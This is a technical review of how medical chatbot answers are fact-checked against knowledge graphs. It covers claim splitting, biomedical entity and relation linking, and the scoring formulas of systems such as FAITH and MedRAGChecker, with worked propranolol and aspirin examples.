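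They proposed two criteria for a claim of the right size. It should mean the same on its own as it did in the original answer, and it should add as little as possible to achieve this. Among the versions that meet the first criterion, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support. For the patient with asthma, a claim that propranolol is suitable for her has to mention the asthma. Adding her age and the brand she takes would mostly make evidence harder to find.

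To measure the harm from adding too much to a claim, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that supported the main fact but not an added detail. Rewriting the claims with a simple prompt made 9.6 percent of them unsupported by adding unnecessary information. A stricter prompt from SAFE, another fact-checking system, reduced this to 1.7 percent, though an answer with dozens of claims could still contain such an error.

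They then tested the opposite problem, too little context, on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. Verdicts on the original atomic claims were correct 68.7 percent of the time. Their own method first asks a language model whether the name is ambiguous, then adds one distinguishing detail. With it, 74.7 percent of verdicts were correct. The simple rewriting prompt reached 76.2 percent but produced much longer claims than necessary. In a sample of 25 claims, the researchers judged 52 percent of their own rewrites both clear and minimal, compared with 16 percent of those from the simple prompt.

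All the methods did poorly at catching false claims. The atomic version caught 22.4 percent of the unsupported claims, and Gunjal and Durrett's method caught 38.8 percent. The test was deliberately hard, used models from 2024 and covered only ambiguous names. In medical answers, the missing context is more often a dose, a disease or a type of patient.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting tends to help when the text is long, the verifying model is weak, and each claim has its own evidence. It often lowers accuracy when the claim is short and a strong model could have checked it whole.

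In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested three ways of splitting text, using verifiers of different strengths. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of their four datasets. The Wikipedia claims averaged 34 tokens and the ChatGPT answers 67.

| Text | Verifier | Not split | Best splitting method | Worst splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
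| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, AlignScore, the weakest verifier, gained accuracy with two of the three splitting methods, while MiniCheck lost accuracy with all three. On the ChatGPT answers, the choice of splitting method mattered more than whether to split at all. The best method produced about five claims per answer, and the worst produced almost nine.

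Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

change in accuracy = A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

Here A(small) is the verifier's accuracy on small claims and A(whole) is its accuracy on the original text. The term e is the chance of an error from a single search for evidence, and E is the combined chance of errors from splitting the text and searching for evidence on each claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that E is 0.10 and e is 0.05. A weak verifier that is right 70 percent of the time on whole texts and 85 percent on small claims gains 10 points from splitting. A strong verifier whose accuracy rises only from 90 percent on whole texts to 93 percent on small claims loses about 2 points.

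Their experiments with text length fit this account. They combined sentences from Bing Chat answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

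Hu and colleagues also examined cases where splitting turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and found four kinds of error: missing context (including lost links such as "because" or "therefore"), vague wording, too many fragments, and changes of meaning. FActScore's splitting method, which aims for very small claims, tended to produce too many fragments. VeriScore's, which keeps only claims that someone could verify, more often left out details. As in medicine, a second check helped. When a language model looked for these errors and revised the claims, accuracy with FActScore's method on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

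The best claim size varies between verifiers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to adjust how finely it splits text based on the verifier's feedback. The system raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitting methods.

Splitting short claims still lowers scores with newer models. When Liu and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3.5 model short claims with their evidence, it scored 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with TriQua. A smaller version dropped further, from 87.6 to 83.5. A claim failed if the model rejected any part of it, so one mistaken rejection would fail a true claim.

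#### Evidence for each claim

Splitting also changes what evidence the verifier needs. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators gave each smaller claim a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the verdict. The researchers then asked Qwen3-14B whether the original rumours were true.

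| What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 56.4 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.7 |
| Small claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 62.7 |
| Small claims without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 58.1 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 54.9 |

Matching the evidence to each claim gave the best result, but only when the model also received correct verdicts from people. Without those verdicts, matched evidence did slightly worse than no splitting. A real checker has to produce the verdicts itself. When Qwen3-14B did this on a smaller test set, the score was 59.6 with matched evidence and 43.4 with repeated evidence.

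Two other datasets had no matched evidence or human verdicts. Splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8 on one, a large collection of claims from many fields, and made no clear difference on the other, a set of claims about COVID-19.

Akhter and colleagues recommend that a model leave a small claim unverified when it is unsure, because a wrong verdict does more damage. Their results give this advice only limited support. A more cautious model, which left 35 percent of the small claims unverified, led to about the same final score as Qwen3-14B, which left 16 percent unverified. The cautious model also identified only 4 percent of the false claims, compared with 31 percent for Qwen3-14B, which in medicine would mean missing almost every dangerous statement.

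A graph lookup normally returns evidence about one pair of entities, so it comes closer to matched evidence than a set of passages does. However, Akhter and colleagues did not test graphs, and the quality of the match depends on the triple. If the extractor drops angina from the answer, for example, a lookup for propranolol and migraine returns nothing about it.

#### Missing information

An answer can also be incomplete even though every claim in it is correct. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked language models whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or did not support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. In one version, the model split the answer into claims. In others, it either judged the answer as a whole, split the reference into claims and looked for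 each one in the answer, or split both texts.

The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on ASQA, a set of general questions. Half of the 400 answers were complete copies of the reference, and the other half gave only some of the required information.

| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Judge the answer whole | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
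| Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
| Split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers as incomplete. Every claim it listed was correct, and the list did not show what was missing. Splitting the reference raised that figure to 87 percent and used about 28 percent more tokens than judging the answer as a whole.

But on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging it whole for every model. Zhang suggests that checking each claim separately makes contradictions easier to notice. Finding contradictions is closer to what most graph checkers try to do, so the weak results on ASQA are a reason to add a check for omissions rather than to stop splitting answers.

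Such a check needs a sensible standard of completeness. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive. By that standard, splitting the reference became the least accurate of the three methods, although they differed by only a few answers. In another test, two models wrote their own full answers to 50 of the questions. The method that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 percent of these as complete, though some may have had gaps.

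For the propranolol answer, splitting the reference would mean listing the drug's contraindications and checking whether the answer mentions each one. A medical graph could supply the list, which would include asthma. But most of the other entries would not apply to this patient, so a checker that required all of them would flag many good answers. The checker would first need to process her question to identify which omission matters.

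## How are the terms of a claim matched to the graph?

Once the checker has its list of triples, it has to find each subject and object in the graph and translate the relation between them into one the graph uses. The first task, entity linking, often means matching a term to a code. *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models* gives the example of C0011860, the UMLS code for type 2 diabetes. A keyword search for the full name would miss a doctor's note that says "T2DM".

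### From spelling to meaning

The simplest method compares spellings. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an answer mentions "haemoptysis" (coughing up blood) and the graph has an entry for "Hemoptysis". Ignoring capital letters removes one difference, but the British and American spellings still don't match exactly. A more forgiving measure is Jaccard similarity. One version cuts each term into overlapping pieces of three letters and calculates

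J = pieces found in both terms ÷ pieces found in either.

The two spellings have 7 pieces in common out of 10, so J is 0.70. Spelling can mislead, though. "Hypoglycemia" scores 0.50 against its opposite, "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), but zero against its synonym, "low blood sugar."

Synonym tables solve this problem for every name they list. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) merges names from many medical vocabularies and gives each concept its own identifier. It contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, or roughly five names per concept, according to the US National Library of Medicine, which maintains it (NLM, 2026). Zhou and colleagues convert both the terms in a claim and the entries in the graph to these identifiers, then compare them. "Haemoptysis" and "Hemoptysis" match because they share an identifier.

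The checker should look up identifiers, because language models often get them wrong from memory. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on two biomedical vocabularies. A model's exposure to an identifier best predicted whether it would link the term correctly, and the models almost always failed on large groups of unused terms.

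No table lists every phrase a chatbot might write, but learned representations can match unlisted phrases by meaning. SapBERT, a language model trained on pairs of UMLS synonyms, turns each name into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that names with the same meaning get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the model represents the names as near-equivalents, but related terms with different meanings can also score highly. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting errors in diagnostic reasoning, therefore looks for an exact name first and then accepts an embedding match only if the cosine similarity is at least 0.9. If both steps fail, a language model reads the medical question and chooses among the closest entries.

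### The BioPortal linking score

Ji and colleagues combine all three kinds of evidence when they link claims to BioPortal, an online collection of biomedical vocabularies:

linking score = 0.3 × string similarity + 0.5 × SapBERT similarity + 0.2 × synonym match.

The checker keeps the highest-scoring entry if its score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it treats the claim as missing from the graph and relies on text alone. The examples below use three-letter pieces to calculate string similarity, and their SapBERT values are invented.

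| Term in the claim | Graph entry | String | SapBERT | Synonym | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| haemoptysis | Hemoptysis | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.885 | Passes |
| bringing up blood | Hemoptysis | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.400 | Fails |
| hypoglycemia | Hyperglycemia | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.525 | Passes, wrongly |

The second row shows a weakness in the weights. If a phrase shares no spelling with the entry and is not a listed synonym, even a SapBERT similarity of 0.99 gives a score of only 0.495. Everyday descriptions of symptoms will often fail for this reason, unless someone adds them to the synonym list. The error in the third row should be rare, because the correct entry for hypoglycemia would score 1 and be chosen. It could happen if the vocabulary had no such entry, and the checker would then look up evidence about the opposite condition.

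### How often does linking fail?

Recent error rates range from about 4 percent to well over half, depending on the text, the vocabulary and the method. *Neighborhood-Aware Dual Biomedical Entity Linking* (Tao and Liu, 2026) compares many linkers, including Tao and Liu's own system, PILOT, on five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of terms for which each linker's first choice was correct.

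| Benchmark | PILOT | SapBERT | GPT-4, prompted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals in abstracts) | 95.8 | 88.6 | 66.3 |
| NCBI (diseases in abstracts) | 93.4 | 92.3 | 59.4 |
| AskAPatient (social media phrases) | 91.7 | 89.0 | – |
| COMETA (health forums on Reddit) | 88.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| MM-ST21pv (21 types of UMLS concept in abstracts) | 74.9 | 50.3 | – |

Even the best linker, PILOT, got a quarter of the terms wrong on MM-ST21pv, the broadest benchmark. Both entities in a triple must be linked correctly. If the errors were independent, PILOT would do this for about 56 percent of triples at its MM-ST21pv accuracy and about 92 percent at its BC5CDR accuracy.

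PILOT first uses a language model to rewrite the term as a standard medical name and identify its broader category. It uses these to retrieve 50 candidates from the vocabulary. One component then scores the candidates by their names, and another uses the sentence in which the term appeared. Removing the second component lowered accuracy on MM-ST21pv from 74.9 to 58.0 percent. A checker should therefore pass the original sentence to its linker along with the triple, which lacks this context.

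These figures may overstate how well the method works. Tao and Liu trained PILOT separately for each benchmark, and none of the five benchmarks consists of chatbot answers or clinical notes. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) warns that results depend on which entities, subfields, periods and document types a benchmark contains.

Off-the-shelf linkers can do much worse on short fragments. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two common ones, MetaMap and scispaCy, on the 40 answer options of ten medical exam questions and checked every link by hand. Only 35.6 percent of MetaMap's links and 46.7 percent of scispaCy's were correct, and the rest were wrong or too generic to be useful. MetaMap still found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, and scispaCy for 36. The sample is small, but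 answer options, like triples, are short and lack context.

Some matching failures are invisible to users. Zeng and colleagues inspected the released code of several question-answering systems and found that when nothing in the question matched the graph, the systems used the entry for serine, an amino acid, as a placeholder. When nothing in the answer matched, they used ethanol. A checker that did the same could return a verdict based on evidence about ethanol instead of reporting that it found no match.

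### Matching the relation

An answer can describe a relation in any words, but a graph has a fixed set of relations. ChemProt, a benchmark of statements about chemicals and proteins, has nine, and the Biolink Model, a shared vocabulary for biomedical graphs, has 284. UMLS keeps 1,037 specific relations from its source vocabularies and sorts them into 13 broad categories. Matching a claim to a broad category is easier but may show little more than that two things are related.

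*RELATE* (Olasunkanmi, Satusky and colleagues, 2025) matches relations in three steps. The system stores descriptions of every relation in the set, along with a negated version of each. For a new phrase, it retrieves the ten descriptions closest in meaning. A language model then reads the source abstract, picks the best relation or "none", and separately records whether the text negates the relation.

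On ChemProt, the final choice of relation was correct 52 percent of the time. The correct relation was among the retrieved candidates 94 percent of the time, but having only nine relations to choose from made this easier. Relation matching could therefore fail on more claims than entity linking does, although one benchmark on chemicals and proteins is weak evidence about medical advice.

A claim can lose part of its meaning when it must be matched to one of the graph's existing relations. "Drug A treats condition B" means that the drug works. "Drug A is used in condition B" means only that people take it for the condition, and "drug A may reduce condition B" expresses uncertainty. If the graph has a single treatment relation, all three become (drug A, treats, condition B). The word "may" can disappear at this step even if the extractor kept it.

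Biolink Model has separate relations for some of these meanings. *applied to treat* covers any drug that patients took for a condition, whether or not it is approved or effective. *studied_to_treat* covers drugs that researchers have tested, but without enough evidence to conclude that they work. The catch-all *treats or applied or studied to treat* is for sources that don't make the meaning clear, and its documentation recommends it for statements that software has extracted from text.

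The graph's own relations can be equally loose. Biolink Model's *treats* lists the "treats" relations in DrugBank and SemMedDB, two widely used databases, as broader than its own. A claim that a drug works could therefore match a "treats" relation that records only that someone tried the drug.

Losing a negation is worse, because it reverses the claim. Suppose a chatbot writes that propranolol is not contraindicated in asthma, which is false and dangerous. Without the "not", the claim becomes (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma). The graph contains that triple, so the checker marks the chatbot's statement as supported. The checker can also mark a correct warning as contradicted, if "Propranolol is not suitable for people with asthma" becomes a claim that it is suitable. Recording negation separately, as Olasunkanmi and colleagues do, prevents both errors only if the checker uses that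 record when it reaches a verdict.

### Matches at the wrong level

A claim may be about a whole class of drugs when the graph has an entry for only one of them, or about one drug when the graph has an entry only for its class. The checker's conclusion depends on which mismatch it finds and on the claim.

| Claim | Triple in the graph | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Propranolol is safe in asthma | (beta-blockers, contraindicated in, asthma) | Contradicted, if the warning applies to the whole class |
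| Beta-blockers prevent migraine | (propranolol, prevents, migraine) | Supported for propranolol only |
| All beta-blockers are safe in asthma | (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma) | Contradicted, because one exception is enough |

Entity linkers can hide such mismatches. When a vocabulary has no exact entry for a term, the people who label benchmarks choose the closest entry, and linkers learn to do the same. Using the broader category helps PILOT find these entries and improves its benchmark score. But a checker that treats the closest entry as an exact match could apply evidence about one drug to its whole class.

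Loose matching also suits some purposes better than others. *Generalizable and scalable multistage biomedical concept normalization leveraging large language models* lists "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar) among the phrases that might indicate type 2 diabetes in a patient's notes. That is reasonable for finding patients who may have the disease. But hyperglycemia has other causes, so a checker should not treat a claim about hyperglycemia as a claim about type 2 diabetes, or the reverse.

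Mappings between the vocabularies of different graphs also sometimes treat a broader term as an equivalent one, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*. They ask for each mapping to include its origin and a confidence score. A checker could likewise record whether each link is exact, broader or narrower.

### What each graph can hold

The main medical graphs differ in purpose as well as size, and a claim that suits one may have no place in another.

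| Graph | Size | Main contents | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | About 3.5 million concepts and over 23 million relationships | Names, classes and relations from almost 200 vocabularies | What something is, what class it belongs to, which findings go with a disease |
| BioPortal | A collection of vocabularies, not a single graph | Classes, links between vocabularies, some indications and contraindications | Much the same as UMLS, plus some claims about drug use and safety |
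| DRKG | About 97,000 entities and 5.8 million relationships | Links between drugs, genes and diseases, for finding new uses of existing drugs | Which drug treats a disease or which gene is involved in it |
| PrimeKG | 17,080 diseases and about four million relationships | Diseases and drugs, with separate relations for approved uses, off-label uses and contraindications | Whether a drug is approved for a disease or ruled out by it |
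| iBKH | 2.4 million entities and 45 types of relation | Diseases, symptoms, drugs, genes and side effects from 18 sources | Which symptoms a disease causes, and links between drugs, genes and diseases |

A checker can combine two graphs. For the propranolol answer, it could match the drug's names through UMLS identifiers and take the relations from PrimeKG.

Dose claims are harder. RxNorm, a UMLS vocabulary, covers drug names and dosages, but a list of the strengths a drug is sold in does not establish how much a particular patient should take.

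The name of a graph also doesn't fully specify what a checker used, because releases differ and systems may keep only some of the source vocabularies. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that used UMLS to help models answer medical questions, and 84 percent did not report which release they used. With the same linker, moving from the first 2020 release to the first 2021 release raised the average number of linked concepts per exam question from 57.7 to 71.8. Several well-known systems kept only two source vocabularies, DrugBank and the Disease Database. In Zeng and colleagues' test on a later release, keeping only those two cut the average from 67.5 to about one.

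Differences in how claims are linked to graphs can also affect comparisons of what the graphs contain. Ji and colleagues found that DRKG covered 62.7 percent of the entity pairs in their claims and BioPortal covered 94.2 percent, a difference that affected the checker's verdicts. They attribute it to the graphs' scope. But they linked claims to DRKG by comparing strings, and to BioPortal with the combined score that also uses SapBERT and synonyms. DRKG may therefore have contained some of the pairs it seemed to lack, under other names.

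## How does a checker turn graph evidence into a verdict?

Once a checker has matched a claim's two entities to the graph, it can look for a direct relation between them. As in the propranolol example, finding the relation stated in the claim supports the claim, and finding an opposite relation contradicts it. This works only if the graph has such a relation and someone has listed which relations are opposites. Some checkers therefore calculate a score and accept the claim if the score is high enough.

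### Scores from lookups

MedRAGChecker, Ji and colleagues' system, runs three lookups when it uses BioPortal and keeps the highest score.

| What the lookup finds | Score |
|---|---|
| The second entity is among the first one's properties, such as its indications or contraindications | 0.9 |
| A mapping between vocabularies connects the two entities | 0.8 |
| The two entities share broader categories in a hierarchy | 0.2 to 0.7, rising with the number shared |

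The first lookup, as Ji and colleagues describe it, checks whether the second entity appears among the first entity's properties but ignores which property it appears under. Asthma is among propranolol's contraindications, so the claim that propranolol suits a patient with asthma could score 0.9. The other two lookups measure whether the entities have similar names or belong to similar categories, which is weak evidence that one treats the other. Contradicting evidence in the graph doesn't lower the score in any of the three lookups, so a low score means only that the checker found little to connect the entities.

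### Scores from paths

When the graph has no direct relation between two entities, a checker can score the path that connects them. The formula that Ciampaglia and colleagues published in 2015 gave lower scores to paths through very general entities and ignored what the relations meant. On simple facts, it scored true statements above false ones at least 95 percent of the time in all four subject areas, after *Correction* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) changed the weakest result from 61 to 100 percent. But on statements from Wikipedia's running text, Ciampaglia and colleagues found only a weak rank correlation between the scores and human ratings, at 0.17 for people's degrees and 0.09 for their institutions.

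Shiralkar and colleagues also accounted for the meaning of the relations by measuring how closely each relation on the path resembles the one in the claim. They count how often each pair of relations shares an entity, give less weight to relations that share entities with almost every other relation, and compare the resulting profiles. Two relations are similar, with a value u close to 1, if they tend to share entities with the same other relations. This method needs no human labels. In medicine, however, "treats" and "contraindicated in" both join drugs to diseases, so they probably have similar profiles despite their opposite meanings.

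Shiralkar and colleagues' main method, Knowledge Stream, combines many paths. It adds up the paths' contributions, each limited by the path's least relevant link. On a graph built from Wikipedia, it took an average of 356 seconds per triple on a laptop. At that rate, an answer with seven claims would take more than 40 minutes to check. Zhou and colleagues' checker, FAITH, uses only the shortest path and adapts a formula that Shiralkar and colleagues designed for single paths.

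#### FAITH's formula

Suppose a path has n relations, r₁ to rₙ, and passes through the intermediate entities m₁ to mₙ₋₁. Let c be the relation in the claim. FAITH first calculates the average similarity in meaning between the path's relations and c:

S = [sim(r₁, c) + … + sim(rₙ, c)] ÷ n.

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the relations' embeddings, which can range from −1 to 1. The score for the claim is then

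W = S ÷ [Σ (e^(100 × PR(mᵢ)) ÷ u(rᵢ, c)) + 1 ÷ u(rₙ, c)],

where the sum runs over the intermediate entities. PR is PageRank, a measure of how central an entity is, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages. It is higher for an entity with many links, especially links from other central entities. The term u is the relation co-occurrence that Shiralkar and colleagues introduced. A lower u makes the bracket larger and the score smaller.

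With a single relation, the sum is empty and the formula reduces to W = S × u. For example, the graph might contain the relation "may prevent" between propranolol and migraine. With invented values of 0.9 for similarity and 0.8 for co-occurrence, the claim that propranolol prevents migraine scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Now take the claim that propranolol is contraindicated in asthma, in a graph that records this only for beta-blockers as a class. The path has two steps, "is a" and "contraindicated in". Suppose their similarities to the claim's relation are 0.4 and 1, their co-occurrence values are 0.5 and 1, and the PageRank of the beta-blocker entry is 0.0001. Then

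S = (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.70

W = 0.70 ÷ (1.01 ÷ 0.5 + 1 ÷ 1) = 0.70 ÷ 3.02 = 0.23.

The claim is true and the path fully justifies it, but it scores less than a third as much as the claim about migraine, partly because of the path's length. If u can be at most 1, as in the original method, each step adds at least 1 to the bracket, so a path with n steps can never score above 1 ÷ n. The score is also low because "is a" does not resemble "contraindicated in", although the inference needs the "is a" step.

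The penalty for general entities usually has little effect. PageRank values normally add up to 1 across the graph. The version of UMLS that Zhou and colleagues used has 3.4 million concepts, so the average value is about 0.0000003. For an entity with that value, the penalty multiplies the term by roughly 1.00003. An entity would need 1 percent of the graph's total PageRank for the penalty to multiply the term by 2.72. In the example above, that would lower the score from 0.23 to 0.11.

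#### Where the sign comes from

FAITH's scores range from −1 to 1. Zhou and colleagues interpret a positive score as agreement with medical knowledge and a negative score as a contradiction. Everything in the bracket is positive, so FAITH can detect a contradiction only when S, the average embedding similarity between the path's relations and the claim's relation, is negative.

Embeddings are unreliable for telling support from contradiction, because opposites occur in similar contexts and often get similar embeddings. For example, a chatbot might claim that propranolol is suitable in asthma when the graph directly links the two as a contraindication. With a similarity of −0.5 and a co-occurrence of 0.8, the claim scores −0.40, and the checker correctly reports a contradiction. If the similarity were +0.5 instead, the score would be +0.40 and the checker would wrongly count the claim as supported.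 An explicit list of opposite relations would avoid this problem for direct links.

It would not solve the problem for longer paths. Suppose the graph lacks the contraindication but records how the drugs work. Propranolol blocks the beta-2 receptor. Salbutamol, the drug in many asthma inhalers, activates the same receptor to open the airways, and it treats asthma. If the search can follow relations in both directions, it finds a path:

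propranolol → blocks → beta-2 receptor → activated by → salbutamol → treats → asthma

Suppose the three relations have similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to "suitable for", and co-occurrence values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Ignoring the tiny PageRank penalty, the score is

W = 0.40 ÷ (2.5 + 2.5 + 1.25) = 0.06.

This score is low but positive, so it counts slightly in favour of giving propranolol to someone with asthma. A pharmacologist would draw the opposite conclusion from the same path, because propranolol blocks the receptor that the treatment needs to activate. The formula averages the similarities, so it cannot represent one step reversing the effect of another. Terbutaline, an asthma drug that does activate the receptor, would have a path of the same shape and could receive almost the same score.

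Many methods ignore the direction of relations because this helps them find paths. Ciampaglia and colleagues got their best results by ignoring direction when they used the graph to predict the parties of US Congress members. In medicine, direction can matter as much as the relation itself, since a drug that causes a condition is different from one that doctors give because of it.

### From claims to the whole answer

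FAITH's score for an answer is the average of its claims' scores, leaving out any claims whose entities it could not match. Suppose an answer contains nine true claims that each score 0.60, and the claim that propranolol suits a patient with asthma, which scores −0.40. Its overall score is

(9 × 0.60 − 0.40) ÷ 10 = 0.50.

Without the dangerous claim, the average would be 0.60. A threshold low enough to accept most good answers would probably accept the dangerous answer too. A harmless answer with ten true claims that the graph supports only through two-step paths, each scoring 0.23, would rank well below the dangerous one. The generator could also raise the dangerous answer's average from 0.50 to 0.55 by adding ten more true claims that scored 0.60.

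An average can still be useful for comparing models over many answers, and FAITH's averages correlated fairly well with clinicians' ratings. FAITH's scores also changed little when answers were reworded. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase every answer ten times, and the standard deviation of the scores was about 1.4 percent of their mean. It was 91 percent for BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference. But the paraphrases kept the medical terms, so they did not test whether entity linking could handle different names for the same concept.

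To protect a patient, a checker should use the lowest score as well as the average. FAITH keeps the score for each claim, so it could flag any answer with a negative score. This would catch the error above only if the claim about asthma received one.

### Scores from embeddings

A path search depends on which relations the graph contains. Another approach learns patterns from the graph and uses them to estimate whether a triple is plausible, even if the graph does not contain it. MedRAGChecker does this with DRKG, using a method called TransE.

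TransE gives every entity a position in space and treats every relation as a movement. During training, it adjusts these so that starting at the subject and making the movement leads close to the object. For a triple (h, r, t), the distance left over is

d = ‖h + r − t‖.

In an invented example with two dimensions, propranolol is at (1, 2) and "treats" is a movement of (2, 1). Adding them gives (3, 3). Migraine is at (3, 3), so its distance from that point is 0, while asthma is at (5, 3), a distance of 2. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

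Ji and colleagues turn the distance into a plausibility score with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

plausibility = σ(−d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^d).

A distance cannot be negative, so e^d is at least 1, the denominator is at least 2, and the plausibility is at most 0.5. A triple with a distance of 0 scores 0.5, a distance of 1 gives 0.27, and a distance of 2 gives 0.12. Most true triples will score below 0.5, because they cannot all have a distance of 0. For example, propranolol treats both migraine and high blood pressure. If both triples had a distance of 0, migraine and high blood pressure would have to be at the same point.

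The best possible score here is 0.5, which as an ordinary probability would mean that a claim is as likely to be true as false. A system that treats the score that way will count it against claims that the text strongly supports. MedRAGChecker has two ways to raise the scores.

It can combine the plausibility with a measure of how closely the words in the claim match the names in the graph:

graph score = (1 − α) × plausibility + α × name match.

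The weight α is tuned on a development set. If it were 0.5, a perfect triple with perfectly matching names would score 0.75. But a false claim that also uses the correct names, with a plausibility of only 0.12, would score 0.56, which looks like mild support.

The other way is to stretch the scores so that the lowest in the development set becomes almost 0 and the highest almost 1. If the original scores ran from 0.05 to 0.45, a score of 0.25 would become 0.5. This keeps the claims in the same order. But the result depends on which claims were in the development set, and the claim with the lowest score ends up close to 0 even if it is true.

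Errors in entity linking also affect the graph score. When annotators examined 100 claims that MedRAGChecker had matched to DRKG, they judged the subject correct in 78 percent and the object correct in 76 percent. When either match was wrong, the plausibility score was calculated for the wrong entity.

### Combining graph and text

MedRAGChecker also scores how strongly the retrieved text supports each claim. Several small medical models give a probability for each of the three verdicts, and the system combines them with weights based on how well each model recognised that verdict on development data. A model that is good at finding contradictions therefore has more influence on whether the system reports one. The combined models reached an average F1 score of 60.5 across the three verdicts, measured against GPT-4.1's labels, so the text score is far from certain.

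To combine the text and graph scores, Ji and colleagues first convert each to log-odds, using logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, higher probabilities have positive log-odds and lower ones have negative log-odds. The combined score is

P = σ(β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph)),

where β is the weight on the text.

Because TransE scores cannot exceed 0.5, even a perfect triple contributes log-odds of zero to the formula. It adds no support for the claim but still takes weight away from the text score. With a text score of 0.90 and a text weight of 0.7, a perfect triple lowers the result to 0.82.

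#### The gate

Combining the scores for every claim lets weak graph evidence interfere with good text evidence. Ji and colleagues therefore add a rule they call selective gating. The system combines the scores only if the graph score is below 0.3 and the text score is above 0.7. Otherwise, it uses only the text score.

With BioPortal, the gate opened for 12.3 percent of the claims the system could match. The share of claims marked as contradicted was 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the gate than when the system combined the scores for every matched claim.

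Under this rule, the graph can only lower the score of a claim that the text seems to support, so it cannot help a true claim that the text fails to support. Ji and colleagues nevertheless report that BioPortal with the gate raised the share of supported claims by 3.4 points over text alone. The gate cannot have caused that increase, which may come from the step that converts the combined score back into one of the three verdicts.

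A veto makes sense for drug safety, where the text may discuss a drug's benefits without mentioning a contraindication. Ji and colleagues examined claims on which the text-only and combined verdicts differed. Adding the graph corrected the verdict for 72 percent of those about side effects and 68 percent of those about drug treatments. It made the verdict worse for 23 percent of those about general lifestyle advice, often because the two entities merely shared a category. These figures are rough because the groups add up to 199 claims, but elsewhere the paper reports only 86 such claims.

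Problems with the scores also affect the gate. With BioPortal, only missing evidence or a few shared categories can produce a score below 0.3, so a low score doesn't indicate conflict. With TransE, any distance above 0.85 gives a plausibility below 0.3. Ji and colleagues found that most of DRKG's scores were below 0.3, so the gate opened almost indiscriminately, and they did not report results for that combination.

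#### The aspirin case

The claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections had a text score of 0.93 and a graph score of 0.05. Ji and colleagues give the combined score as 0.18, low enough to reject the claim. They do not state the text weight for this case, but the three numbers determine it:

β × 2.59 − (1 − β) × 2.94 = −1.52

β = 0.26.

The graph therefore had almost three times as much influence as the text, but the paper recommends a text weight of 0.7 and an acceptance threshold of 0.5 for new datasets. The table shows how the result changes with the weight and includes a perfect TransE triple with the same text score for comparison.

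| Text weight | Aspirin claim (graph 0.05) | Perfect triple (graph 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

With the recommended settings, the system would accept the dangerous claim. At a text weight of 0.7, the graph score would have to fall below about 0.002 to bring the combined score under 0.5. An appendix to the paper gives another version of the case, with a graph score of −0.70 and a combined score of 0.20. A negative number has no log-odds, so the published formula cannot have produced that version. The case clearly illustrates how a graph could correct an entailment model, but it is weak evidence that the recommended system would do so.

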